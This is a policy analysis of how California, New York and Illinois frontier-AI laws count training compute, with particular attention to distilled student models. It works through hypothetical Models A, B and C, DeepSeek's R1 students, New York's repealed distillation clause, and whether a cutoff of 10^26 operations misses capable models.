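New York and Illinois copied California's definitions almost word for word. The table compares California's law with the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute cutoff | Over 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
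| Money test for most duties | Revenue over $500 million, with affiliates | Same | Same |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Main duties of large developers | Safety framework, risk summaries, reports on internal use | As in California, plus an ownership statement and a share of the regulator's costs | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit |
| Maximum civil penalty for most violations | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Same as New York |
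| Status | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Takes effect 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |

New York's governor signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 and signed an amendment replacing it in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended Act applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities. A July 2026 bill, the New York State Assembly's *A. 11636* (2026), would require large developers to hire an outside verifier every year but would not change the cutoff.

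Illinois became the first state to require audits when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor checks whether a large developer has followed the rules on frameworks and transparency reports. An audit could therefore uncover a mistake about a model the developer treats as covered, but the Act does not expressly require the auditor to recalculate the compute of models the developer has left out. A company with no frontier model is never audited.

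Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws a de facto national standard because they are so similar. Developers can make one calculation for all three states, and a model that is not covered in California is not covered in New York or Illinois either. More states may follow. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* counts bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as part of the same trend, though it notes that the federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI.

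All three laws mainly require disclosure. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that disclosure is the right place to start because AI changes faster than detailed rules can keep up with. The same argument counts against writing a fixed compute figure into the definition of a covered model. If training keeps getting more efficient, that figure will cover a shrinking share of capable models, however flexible the duties are.

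### Classifying Models A, B and C

Under SB 53 the result for each model depends first on compute. The developer's revenue matters only if the model is above the cutoff.

| Model | Compute that counts | Frontier model? | Duties if revenue is over $500 million | Duties if revenue is lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, teacher | 1.9×10^26 | Yes | All | Basic duties only |
| B, trained from random weights | 1.2×10^24 | Probably not | None | None |
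| B, if its developer had built it from A's weights | 1.9×10^26 | Probably | All | Basic duties only |
| C, efficient model | 6×10^25 | No | None | None |

Model A's developer is covered even if it never releases the model. Under the Act, deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, so a company that kept A in house would not have to publish a transparency report on it. A large company would still have to cover A in its safety framework and assess the risks of using it internally. Using A to write training text for a student model arguably counts as internal use.

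Model C's provider has the systemic-risk duties in the EU unless it can rebut the presumption, but it has no duties for C in California, even if another model makes it a large frontier developer. If the company gave C more than another 4×10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, C would exceed California's cutoff.

Model B is harder to classify because SB 53 doesn't mention teacher models. The most natural reading is that B's "original training run" is the one that set B's own weights, and that nobody fine-tuned or modified A to make B. New York's legislative history supports this reading. The legislature originally passed a separate clause for distilled models, described in Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, and later removed it. That clause would have been unnecessary if the ordinary wording already counted the teacher's compute.

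An attorney general who wanted to cover B could reply that the counting rule's list of what the total "shall include" is not necessarily complete, so the compute used to run A and produce B's training text should also count. But even if A wrote all of that text, B's total would be 9.2×10^24 operations, the same as under the EU's rules and less than a tenth of the American cutoff of 10^26. To reach the cutoff that way, the developer would have had to generate about twelve times as much text as it used. Only counting A's own training compute would put B over the cutoff, and the rule's wording gives little support for that.

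The answer changes if B's developer starts from A's weights, for example by removing parts of the network and retraining the rest. A is then a "preceding foundation model", and its training counts toward B's total as the original run. If the company that made A does this, B is probably a frontier model. If another company uses a copy of A's weights, B's total is the same, but that company has used only about 1.2×10^24 operations itself and is probably not a frontier developer.

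The Commission's guidelines settle some of these questions for the EU, but in California only a court or an amendment could settle them, because the legislature took away the attorney general's power to adjust the definition. New York's Act includes a section on rulemaking authority, so its regulator may be able to give guidance sooner.

Until then, developers classify their own models with little outside scrutiny. SB 53's transparency report does not have to state how much compute went into a model, and a company that decides its model is below the cutoff does not have to tell anyone. If the company has no other frontier model, the Act's whistleblower protections do not cover its staff either. A developer with a model like B should keep a written record of where the initial weights came from, because that could decide whether each of the three laws covers the model.

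## Counting the compute behind a distilled model and writing the count into law

A law on distilled models has to specify how much of the teacher's compute counts toward the student's total. Epoch AI points out that distillation uses compute to train the student, produce the teacher's outputs, and train the teacher. A legislator can count only the student's training, add the teacher's outputs, or count all three. For Model B, a hypothetical student of Model A, the largest of these totals is almost 170 times the smallest.

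### Model B under three counts

| What the law counts | Compute added | Total for Model B | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The student's own training | 1.2×10^24 | 1.2×10^24 | No | No |
| Also the teacher's generation of 10^13 tokens | 8×10^24 | 9.2×10^24 | No | No |
| Also the teacher's own training | 1.92×10^26 | 2.0×10^26 | Yes | Yes |

The compute used in the student's training run is the easiest figure to obtain, because the student's developer has all the records. California's SB 53 probably also counts this figure. But counting only this compute puts B in the same category as any other model trained with 1.2×10^24 operations, even though B learned from a far more capable model.

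Adding the outputs makes a large difference when the teacher is much bigger than the student. A teacher with N_T active parameters needs about 2N_T operations to write a token, and a student with N_S parameters needs about 6N_S to learn from it. If the student reads each token once, the ratio of generation to training is

2N_T / 6N_S = N_T / 3N_S

Generation therefore takes more compute than the student's training whenever the teacher has more than three times as many active parameters as the student. A has 20 times as many as B, so generation takes about 6.7 times as much compute as training B. The ratio is the same if the teacher only supplies probabilities for existing text.

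B's total of 9.2×10^24 is close enough to the European cutoff for small choices to matter. If the developer threw away one in every eleven tokens that A wrote, counting the discarded tokens would bring B's total to 10^25. A law also has to specify how to count generation compute when several students learn from the same text. If the developer may divide it among ten students, each adds only 8×10^23 to its total, and the developer can lower every total by training more students. Counting the full amount for each student prevents this, and it is fair because each one learned from all the text.

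Once the law adds the teacher's training, A accounts for 95% of the total, so a student a tenth of B's size would have almost the same count. For a teacher this large, full counting effectively tests whether the teacher was above the cutoff.

### DeepSeek's distilled models

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason step by step, along with several smaller models distilled from it. Its paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), explains that R1 started from the company's V3 base model. V3's pretraining took about 3.3×10^24 operations, based on the parameter and token counts in *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025). This estimate fits the chip time reported in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which is 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens. Together, the two figures imply that each chip sustained about 3.4×10^14 operations per second, a plausible speed for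 that chip.

Reinforcement learning adds less than that, though how much less is uncertain. Epoch AI put it at about a fifth of pretraining for R1-Zero, R1's experimental predecessor. The settings in DeepSeek's paper imply a lower figure. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps on 512 answers each, with a limit of 32,768 tokens per answer for the first 8,200 steps and 65,536 after that, which makes at most 2.1×10^11 tokens. Generating each token takes 2N operations and training on it takes 6N, where N is 37 billion, so the total is about 6×10^22 operations, or 2% of pretraining. Attention takes a lot of compute for such long answers, but even tripling the total leaves it under 6%. This count uses Epoch AI's higher estimate to be safe, which brings the teacher's training to about 3.9×10^24 operations.

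Training the students took little additional compute. DeepSeek collected about 800,000 samples for fine-tuning, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), and also used them to train the students. If every sample had been 32,768 tokens long, generating them with R1 would have taken about 2×10^21 operations, less than a thousandth of the compute used to train R1. The teacher's training, the samples and the student's fine-tuning together come to about 4×10^24 operations, which is less than half the European cutoff and a twenty-fifth of the American one.

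But DeepSeek trained these students from existing models, not random weights. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) names two of them, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which began as an open model from Alibaba, and R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which began as one from Meta. If Meta trained its model on about 15 trillion tokens, roughly as many as V3, counting both the starting model and the teacher would bring the 70-billion-parameter student to 10^25, so it could fall on either side of the European threshold. The 32-billion-parameter student would stay below the threshold unless its starting model was trained on more than 30 trillion tokens.

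Counting upstream compute therefore does not bring every capable student model within the law's scope. It works for B because A is enormous. R1 was itself an efficient model, so its students stay far below 10^26 operations even with all upstream compute included.

### Counting everything a developer spends

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, propose seven principles for a counting standard. The main one is that a developer should count all the compute it spends on a project, including preparing data, training a teacher model, and training versions it later abandons. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends a narrower count that leaves out abandoned versions and repeated calculations. Casper and colleagues object that companies would then move work into the exempt activities.

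DeepSeek said it had trained V3 for less than $6 million, but that figure leaves out the cost of developing R1, which DeepSeek used as a teacher for the finished version of V3. Adding R1's whole compute total to V3's, however, would count the same pretraining twice, because R1 was built from V3's base model. The result would be about 7×10^24 operations instead of 4×10^24. A legal standard should require that each operation be counted only once.

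Casper and colleagues would allow two exemptions:

- Developers would not count the compute behind open models and data that they got free from others. Often nobody knows how much it was, and anyone else could start from the same place. If the developer itself released the resource within, say, six months before the project began, it would still count. Formal partners would be treated as one developer.
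- Developers would not count work that only reduces risks to society, such as removing abusive images from the data or testing for national security risks. They would have to justify each exemption.

The remaining principles deal with administration. Developers could use reasonable estimates, but would have to submit an itemised report that an auditor could check. The law would set separate cutoffs for cost and compute, and would apply to a model that passed either one. With only one cutoff, a company could stay under it by switching between model-written text, which is cheap but takes a lot of compute, and human-written text, which is expensive but takes none. Regulators would also update the standard, perhaps every three or six months.

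Under these principles, B's total depends on who made A. If one company made both, the total is 2.0×10^26. If B's developer downloaded A from another company, A's training does not count but running A to write the text does, so the total is 9.2×10^24. If B's developer paid to use a closed version of A, the principles clearly count that use. They are less clear about A's training, but the natural reading excludes it because B's developer did not do that training.

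Identical students could therefore have compute totals that differ by a factor of more than twenty. That makes sense if the law is meant to regulate companies with large resources, but is hard to defend if the law is meant to catch dangerous models. The reason for exempting open models is that their abilities are already available to everyone. That reason does not apply to a closed teacher with safeguards, whose student may pass on the abilities without the safeguards.

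### Adjusting the cutoff for the training method

In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) suggest different rules for different ways of saving compute. They wrote with the EU AI Act and President Biden's executive order in mind, but their proposals would also fit the state laws.

**Fine-tuning.** Most fine-tuning takes less than 1% of the compute used for pretraining, and regulators could not track the tens of thousands of modified models online. Pistillo and Villalobos would count it only when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, in one round or several. They derive the figure from a 2022 scaling study known as Chinchilla. Test loss there varies by about 1% by chance, so they take a 2% fall as the smallest reliable improvement. With a scaling exponent of 0.15, that requires

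0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

or 14.4% more compute, which they round up. The result is very sensitive to the exponent. With the value of about 0.05 that Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020, the same calculation gives 50%.

A more serious problem is that loss does not measure what reasoning training adds. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which it believes OpenAI built from GPT-4o using less than 10% extra compute. The score on a test of graduate-level science questions rose from 48% to 77%, partly because o1 spends longer on each answer. A 15% rule would not count that training. It would be simpler to count all fine-tuning, as the EU does, and to spare small companies in some other way.

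Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that the law could either cover a student whenever its teacher is above the cutoff, or apply a cutoff ten times lower to distilled models: 10^25 operations in the United States and 10^24 in the EU. The first option covers B in both places. The second covers B in the EU, where B's training run alone just reaches the lower cutoff. It doesn't cover B in the United States, even if the law also counts the compute A used to generate text.

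The tenfold reduction rests on weak evidence. The student model Orca used a tenth as much compute as ChatGPT, one of its teachers, and MiniMA used a fiftieth as much as its teacher. But those comparisons do not show how much compute an equally capable model would have needed without a teacher. In an experiment that compared distilled and ordinary models, the best distilled models reached the same performance with 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold reduction. Another experiment found a nearly tenfold reduction, but in reinforcement-learning agents, not language models. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that most such experiments were not designed to measure savings. A cutoff 2.5 times lower would be 4×10^24 in the EU, and B would exceed it only because the EU also counts the compute A used to write text. In the United States it would be 4×10^25, far above B's total.

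A developer can also use **model expansion**, which means adding parameters to a small trained model and continuing to train it. The larger model learns faster because part of it already works. Pistillo and Villalobos collected studies that found compute savings of 20–76%. For models made this way, they suggest a cutoff of 5×10^25 operations in the United States and 5×10^24 in the EU, or 2×10^25 and 2×10^24 to be cautious. Model C took 6×10^25 operations. If its developer had expanded it from a smaller model, the 5×10^25 cutoff would cover it, but an equally capable model trained from scratch with the same compute would stay exempt. A regulator would need to know how the developer trained a model to determine which cutoff applied.

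### What a student's developer can know

A company that made both the teacher and the student knows the teacher's compute. Anyone who uses an open teacher also knows it if the developer has published the model's active parameters and training tokens, as DeepSeek did for V3. Customers of a closed model usually don't know either number.

Casper and colleagues would let that customer estimate the compute from context and from the market price of compute, much as accountants estimate the fair value of an asset. Suppose A's owner charges $1 per million tokens, so B's developer pays $10 million for its text. At $2 per chip-hour, with each chip sustaining 10^15 operations per second, $10 million buys 1.8×10^25 operations. That is more than twice what A used, because the price includes profit and other costs. The estimate would put B above the European cutoff, although its true total is below it.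 If A's owner sold access at a loss, the estimate could be too low.

The price is an even weaker guide to how much compute went into training A. Finding out whether A is above a cutoff is much easier, and Pistillo and Villalobos's first option requires only that. Governments could publish which models are above the cutoff. The EU must already keep a public list of models with systemic risk. New York's amended law, as published by the New York State Senate, requires a public list of large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements, but not a list of their models. If covered developers had to name each covered model, their customers could look up the teacher.

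A list like this would not help with a teacher that its developer keeps secret. Pistillo and Villalobos describe a company that trains a model above the cutoff, never releases it, and sells only a student below the cutoff. SB 53 applies to unreleased models, so in California the company should already be treating the teacher as covered. But outsiders may not know that the teacher exists, and a regulator would have to inspect the company's records to find out whether the student had such a teacher.

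### How far the duties pass down

Under full counting, a teacher the size of A would put all its students above both cutoffs, including one fine-tuned for $100 on a few thousand of A's answers. Full counting could also cover the students of those students. The internet now contains a great deal of text written by large models, so on a literal reading almost every new language model has a large teacher in its history. A law that covered them all would no longer single out a few models.

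A drafter can stop this by looking only at the direct teacher. Under Pistillo and Villalobos's first option, a student of B would be exempt because B itself took only 1.2×10^24 operations. But a company could then distil A into B and B into a third model, and sell only the third, though the models would probably lose some ability at each step. A law could prevent this workaround by treating all distillation within one company, or between formal partners, as a single project.

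The $100 model would be exempt if the law covered only students above a minimum amount of compute. The compute used to generate the teacher's text for the student should count toward that minimum, since otherwise a developer could spend heavily on good text, train the student on it briefly, and stay below the minimum.

A law's reach also depends on how it defines distillation. Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that developers now often use distillation to create synthetic training data, which differs somewhat from the 2015 method. A law that covered only students that copy a teacher's probabilities would miss much of what developers do today. If it covered any training on a model's outputs, it would need a minimum or an exemption for public text to keep its scope reasonable.

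### Outputs taken without permission and public text

Some developers train on outputs they were not allowed to collect. In February 2026, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and harvested its models' outputs, according to Just Security. Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude.

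Those exchanges would add very little to a compute count. Even if each one contained 10,000 tokens and the teacher was as large as A, generating them would take about 1.3×10^23 operations, roughly 1% of the European cutoff. Only the teacher's training could add much. If OpenAI's outputs went into V3 or R1, a full count for DeepSeek's students should also include the compute used to train an OpenAI model, which DeepSeek has no way of knowing.

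A counting rule should treat outputs the same way whether or not the developer had permission to use them. If the rule counted only outputs that the developer had bought or licensed, taking them would produce a lower total than paying for them. Outputs taken without permission are harder to count, because self-reporting is least reliable for them. LawAI thinks a trade-secret claim over distillation is very unlikely to succeed under current law, but notes that distillation often breaks the terms of service. A developer that listed such outputs in an itemised report would therefore give evidence to the company it took them from. The teacher's owner can use its logs to show how much text certain accounts collected, but not which model was later trained on it.

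The US government has so far treated unauthorised distillation as a problem of theft and foreign competition. In April 2026 a House committee advanced a bill that would create a public list of those responsible and authorise sanctions, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The bill might make the practice rarer, but it would not set rules for how regulators classify the resulting models.

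A developer that trains on public text may not know that a model wrote it, or which model did, so an exemption is reasonable. Both the EU's guidelines and Casper and colleagues provide one. The EU's version has a loophole for a developer that publishes its own synthetic text before training on it. Casper and colleagues' six-month rule would largely close it. If the company that made A published the 10^13 tokens and started work on B a month later, it would still have to count them. The company could avoid counting them by waiting more than six months, but that is a long delay in this industry.

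### The objection that nobody can isolate the compute

AI companies object that they cannot isolate the compute they use for synthetic data. The same chips may serve customers at one time of day and generate training text at another, and several models may learn from the same text. Epoch AI's post, written with policy staff at Google DeepMind, adds that models now do much more than write text. Moonshot used models to build practice environments, with tools, tasks and grading rules, for its Kimi K2 model. Developers also use models to judge, filter and rewrite data.

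For text that ends up in the training set, the objection is weak. A developer can estimate the compute without metering its chips, because it knows which model wrote the text and can multiply the number of tokens by 2N. To include discarded text, it divides the result by the share of text it kept. Epoch AI, an outsider with much less information, calculated that generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining the model, even though the size of the teacher, OpenAI's GPT-4o, is secret. The objection did not persuade EU legislators, who listed synthetic data generation among the activities that count in Recital 111 of the AI Act.

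The objection is stronger for filtering, practice environments and general research, where there may be no simple count of tokens and the work may help several models. Casper and colleagues accept that there will be grey areas. To handle them, they propose the itemised report, in which the developer lists each activity, explains its estimate and justifies any omissions. An auditor can then dispute one line instead of the whole total. Even a few records can help a great deal. DeepSeek's published settings for R1-Zero, for example, point to a much smaller figure for reinforcement learning than Epoch AI's estimate.

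Precision matters most near a cutoff. A 10% error in the generation figure is enough to move B across the European line, and the EU accepts estimates accurate to within 30%. The same error would not move a model at 2×10^26 or 10^24 across that line.

### New York's distillation clause

New York's legislature is the only one of the three that passed a rule for distilled models. The version of the RAISE Act it approved in June 2025 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025) defined a frontier model in two ways. A model qualified if its training took more than 10^26 operations and the compute cost more than $100 million. A model also qualified if its developer made it by "applying knowledge distillation to a frontier model" of that first kind, at a compute cost of more than $5 million.

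The bill defined knowledge distillation as any supervised learning technique that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities". This definition covered training on the larger model's synthetic text as well as on its output probabilities. It might not have covered reinforcement learning in which the larger model only grades the smaller model's answers.

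Assembly Member Alex Bores, who sponsored the bill, said in *The RAISE Act*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, that the clause was largely a response to DeepSeek. He wanted the law to cover companies, especially overseas, that create similar risks by copying an ability, as well as those that develop it first. He acknowledged that the clause would not have covered the DeepSeek models that had caused the alarm because, by his account, their teacher was an OpenAI model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

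An earlier version of the New York State Senate bill used the $5 million figure to define large developers rather than distilled models. Under that version, a company that was already a large developer could have faced the full duties for a student model that cost a few hundred dollars. Moving the figure into the definition of a frontier model fixed this.

But the clause would have missed Model B. The bill counted only the cost of the final training run, at average cloud prices. At the same chip speed and price of $2 per chip-hour, B's final run costs about $670,000. To reach the $5 million floor, a student's own run would need 9×10^24 operations, almost as many as the EU's cutoff for any model. If the bill had included the cost of generating A's text, B's counted cost would have been about $5.1 million, just enough to qualify. The floor would also have exempted larger students each year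 as computing became cheaper.

The bill's duties applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. The company that made A would have met this threshold with A alone. A separate company that trained one student for $6 million would not have, whichever model was its teacher. The clause would therefore have done little about the next small company to surprise people with a cheap model, although Bores had that case in mind. He gave the example of a company that trains 20 students for $5 million each.

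Few companies seemed likely to meet the conditions. When the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked OpenAI's o3-pro model how many distilled models cost more than $5 million, it answered that there were probably none yet, and that about six companies besides the makers of the largest models might train one by 2029. This was a chatbot's guess, but it is roughly consistent with the bill's own numbers. The $100 million test makes it unlikely that start-ups would have obligations because they build on frontier models, though the AI Alliance, a group that promotes open-source AI, warned that they would. The group argued more plausibly that start-ups would lose models they depend on if large companies stopped releasing open models to avoid the duties.

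### Why New York removed it

AI companies lobbied to make the bill more like California's SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). In December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing its entire text with SB 53's, dropping the distillation clause. Lapowsky, in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, quotes someone who had seen the proposal: "They just let China off the hook." That overstates what the clause would have done. The governor's spokesperson declined to discuss the details.

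Legislators then won back some stricter provisions, as Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports, but not the distillation clause. Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms that the amendments removed both that clause and the $100 million cost test.

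The governor gave a general reason in her approval message, objecting that the bill would impose broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*). The quoted passage does not mention distillation. The clause was vague about how to judge whether a student's capabilities were "similar or equivalent", but it was most likely removed because SB 53 had nothing like it, not because anyone had decided that the state should exempt distilled models.

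New York could still return to the question, because the law gives broad rulemaking power to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The office could perhaps decide that the "original training run" includes generating the text a developer produces for it. Counting the teacher's training would be much harder to justify, because the legislature repealed a clause that covered some distilled models. From 2028 the office must also send the governor and legislative leaders a yearly report, in which it can recommend changes to the law. If it recommends a new clause, the clause should set its minimum in operations instead of dollars and count the compute used to generate the teacher's text. A minimum of 5×10^24 operations, for example, would cover Model B and would not rise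 as chips became cheaper.

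## Checking which capable models fall below the line

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish of Anthropic wrote on X that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that "have pushed the frontier of capabilities". The figure covers pretraining as well as reinforcement learning and other late stages of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong.

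The disclosure is good evidence that a cutoff of 10^26 misses capable models, but it doesn't show how many, since "most" could mean just over half. McCandlish gave no total for any single model and did not explain how Anthropic counts, so it's unclear whether the figures include the compute used to write synthetic training text. Vladimir Nesov, who quotes the post in the same discussion, guesses that Claude Mythos, Fable and probably Opus 5.5 took more than 10^26, and that several earlier Opus models took less. If he is right, the cutoff still covers Anthropic's strongest models but not the next strongest.

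Some of the capable models below California's threshold are probably above the European one. IT之家 reports that McCandlish expects a threshold of 10^25, which Anthropic now favours for large developers, to cover more Claude models. Like Model C, those models would be subject to duties in the EU but not in California.

Anthropic had reasons both to withhold this information and to publish it. McCandlish concedes that publishing it hurts the company competitively, and he expects a lower cutoff to affect Anthropic more than most developers. But Anthropic went public in November, and claiming to train more efficiently than its rivals makes it look good.

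### Scoring a cutoff against models with known compute

To check a compute cutoff, a regulator lists models with their training compute and their scores on a test, decides what score counts as capable, then counts the capable models below the cutoff (misses) and the weak models above it (false alarms). The scores should come from one tester if possible, because results vary with how the tester words the questions and how long an answer it allows.

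The table applies this method to six open models from 2024 and early 2025, whose developers published enough to calculate the totals. The scores come from DeepSeek's papers on V3 and R1 and are for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions on which guessing would earn 25%. The last two models were made by training existing models on R1's outputs. Their totals include the existing models' training but leave out R1's own, as the EU's rules do.

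| Model | Training compute | Science score | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 3.8×10^25 | 51.1% | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-72B (Alibaba) | 7.8×10^24 | 49.0% | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3×10^24 | 59.1% | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.9×10^24 | 71.5% | No |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 6.3×10^24 | 65.2% | No |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 3.5×10^24 | 62.1% | No |

If a score of 60% counts as capable, R1 and the two models distilled from it qualify, but all three fall below both the European and American cutoffs. The European cutoff also covers Llama 3.1 405B, which scores below 60%. Lowering the cutoff to 3.4×10^24 would cover the three capable models, but it would also cover Qwen2.5-72B, another model that scores below 60%. No compute cutoff can correctly classify all six models, because the two weakest used the most compute.

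The count changes with the pass mark. At 50%, Llama 3.1 405B becomes a correct catch and V3 becomes a fourth miss. A regulator should repeat the count at several pass marks before drawing conclusions.

Six models are too few to give a reliable error rate, and these six are unrepresentative. Three of them learned to reason from the same DeepSeek training. The sample also leaves out the thousands of weak models trained with very little compute, which all of these cutoffs correctly exempt. None of the six would count as highly capable in late 2026, so a current test needs newer models and harder questions. Compute totals for the leading closed models are hard to find, although their scores are easy to find.

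### How far off outside estimates can be

When a developer publishes a model's active parameters and training tokens, an outsider can usually estimate its training compute closely with the 6ND formula. For a closed model, the outsider has to guess how many chips the developer used, for how long and how efficiently.

If a company is known to have 50,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, reasonable guesses about how it used them can put a model on either side of the American cutoff. Training for 60 days at 30% of peak speed would use 7.8×10^25 operations, while training for 120 days at 50% would use 2.6×10^26.

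Sometimes it is unclear which earlier model a model was built on. Epoch AI acknowledges that GPT-4o is only its best guess for the basis of OpenAI's o1. Its totals also leave out the compute for synthetic data, so its figure for Model B would be less than a seventh of the EU's. Anyone who uses a public database's figure to classify a model has to check what the figure includes.

The errors may also tend to be overestimates. McCandlish says that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude. Someone could make that mistake by assuming that a model with excellent scores must have had an enormous training run. Such an estimate is useless for testing a cutoff, because it already assumes that compute and ability go together.

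The count should account for error in the compute estimates. If estimates for closed models can be wrong by a factor of three, a model with an estimate between 3×10^25 and 3×10^26 could be on either side of the 10^26 line. The regulator can count once with all such models above the line and once with all of them below. If the two counts support different conclusions, the estimates are too rough to settle the question and the regulator needs the developers' records. California's legislature anticipated part of this problem. When the state's technology department recommends changes to SB 53's definitions, it must consider whether outsiders could verify who is covered, according to the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*.

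### How much ability a student keeps

DistilBERT took about 3% as much compute to train as its teacher, BERT, and scored 77.0 on a standard set of language tests, compared with BERT's 79.5. Both models are far too small for any of these laws to cover, so the result shows how well distillation can work but not that it keeps dangerous models outside regulation.

DeepSeek's student models are more relevant to the legal question. The next table compares three of them with their teacher model and GPT-4o, again using scores from DeepSeek's R1 paper. The mathematics test is the 2024 AIME, a difficult competition for American school students.

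| Model | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| 70-billion-parameter student | 70.0% | 65.2% |
| 32-billion-parameter student | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| 1.5-billion-parameter student | 28.9% | 33.8% |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 9.3% | 49.9% |

The 32-billion-parameter student scored 91% as high as its teacher in mathematics and 87% as high in science. Even if every fine-tuning sample had been the maximum length, one pass through them would have taken only 0.15% of the compute used to train the student's base model.

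DeepSeek also trained the same 32-billion-parameter starting model without a teacher, using more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. That version scored 47.0% in mathematics, against 72.6% for the distilled one. The two versions had the same size and pretraining, so a strong starting model doesn't explain the distilled version's result by itself. The teacher's answers are the most likely source of the difference.

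The smallest student shows why the choice of test matters. It easily beat GPT-4o in mathematics but did much worse in science. A regulator who tested only mathematics would count it as a capable model that the cutoff missed, but one who tested only science would not. A student learns what its teacher's examples contain, so it can be excellent at one thing and poor at most others. For a safety law, the relevant tests are those that measure the abilities legislators worry about, such as helping with weapons or cyberattacks. A student could be strong in one of those and still have unimpressive scores on general tests.

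Evidence of this quality is scarcer for the leading models of 2026 because large laboratories generally keep their total training compute secret. The Claude models are the best example from that year, but it isn't clear from them how much distillation contributed. Anthropic's statement would still be true if the company had trained some of them on the outputs of a larger Claude and counted only the compute for their own training. To find out, a regulator would have to ask which model was the teacher, how much compute its training used, and how both models scored on the same tests.

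### Better algorithms

McCandlish credits algorithms for much of the recent progress and expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the research. The estimate cited earlier is that the compute needed for a given ability halves every nine months. At that rate, it would have fallen about 17-fold since October 2023, when President Biden's order set the first American cutoff. An ability that took 10^26 operations then would take about 6×10^24 now. This figure is rough because the estimate predates the recent acceleration and the pace may differ between abilities.

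Efficiency gains may also differ with the size of the training run. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) explains that many improvements do little for a small model and a lot for a large one. In his example, which uses invented numbers, a design that uses only some of a model's parameters for each token might make training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and four times as efficient at 10^25. If that pattern is common, academic experiments on small models will understate what large companies gain. The savings would be greatest near the legal cutoffs, where few outsiders can afford to measure them.

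After a small amount of reinforcement learning for reasoning, o1 scored 95% on a set of hard mathematics problems, compared with 50% for GPT-4o. Epoch AI judges that OpenAI would have achieved almost nothing by spending the same compute on more pretraining. A law that adds up operations counts compute for both kinds of training equally.

That part of the gap could narrow, however. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while compute for pretraining was growing four- to fivefold a year. Reasoning training can't stay a small share of the total for long at that pace. Once it makes up most of the compute, it will push models towards the cutoff like any other training.

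Epoch AI points out that legislators could keep up by periodically revising the compute threshold if better pretraining were the only change. It doubts that revision is enough when developers keep inventing new ways to spend compute and nobody understands well how these combine. backslashN is more pessimistic, based on the Claude figures. Some proposed international agreements would let everyone share better algorithms, and would monitor only the large chip clusters that could exploit them. backslashN concludes that if 10^26 operations or fewer can produce a leading model, many more clusters would have to be monitored.

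The price per answer can fall while training compute rises, so a falling price is not evidence that capable models are falling below the line. The price depends on the cost of running the finished model, the price of chips and the profit margin. For example, a model the size of Model B trained on 10^15 tokens would exceed both cutoffs but cost only a twentieth as much per token to run as Model A. Developers who expect many customers have a reason to train a smaller model on more data, because they pay for training once but for running the model with every answer.

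### Compute spent after training

A finished model can also do better if it has more time to work on a problem, because it can reason at greater length or make many attempts and keep the best. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that an ability which takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers at once might take only 10^24 in one that uses these methods. This reduction can't apply to every task. Making many attempts helps most when there is a way to recognise the right one, such as running a program to see if it works.

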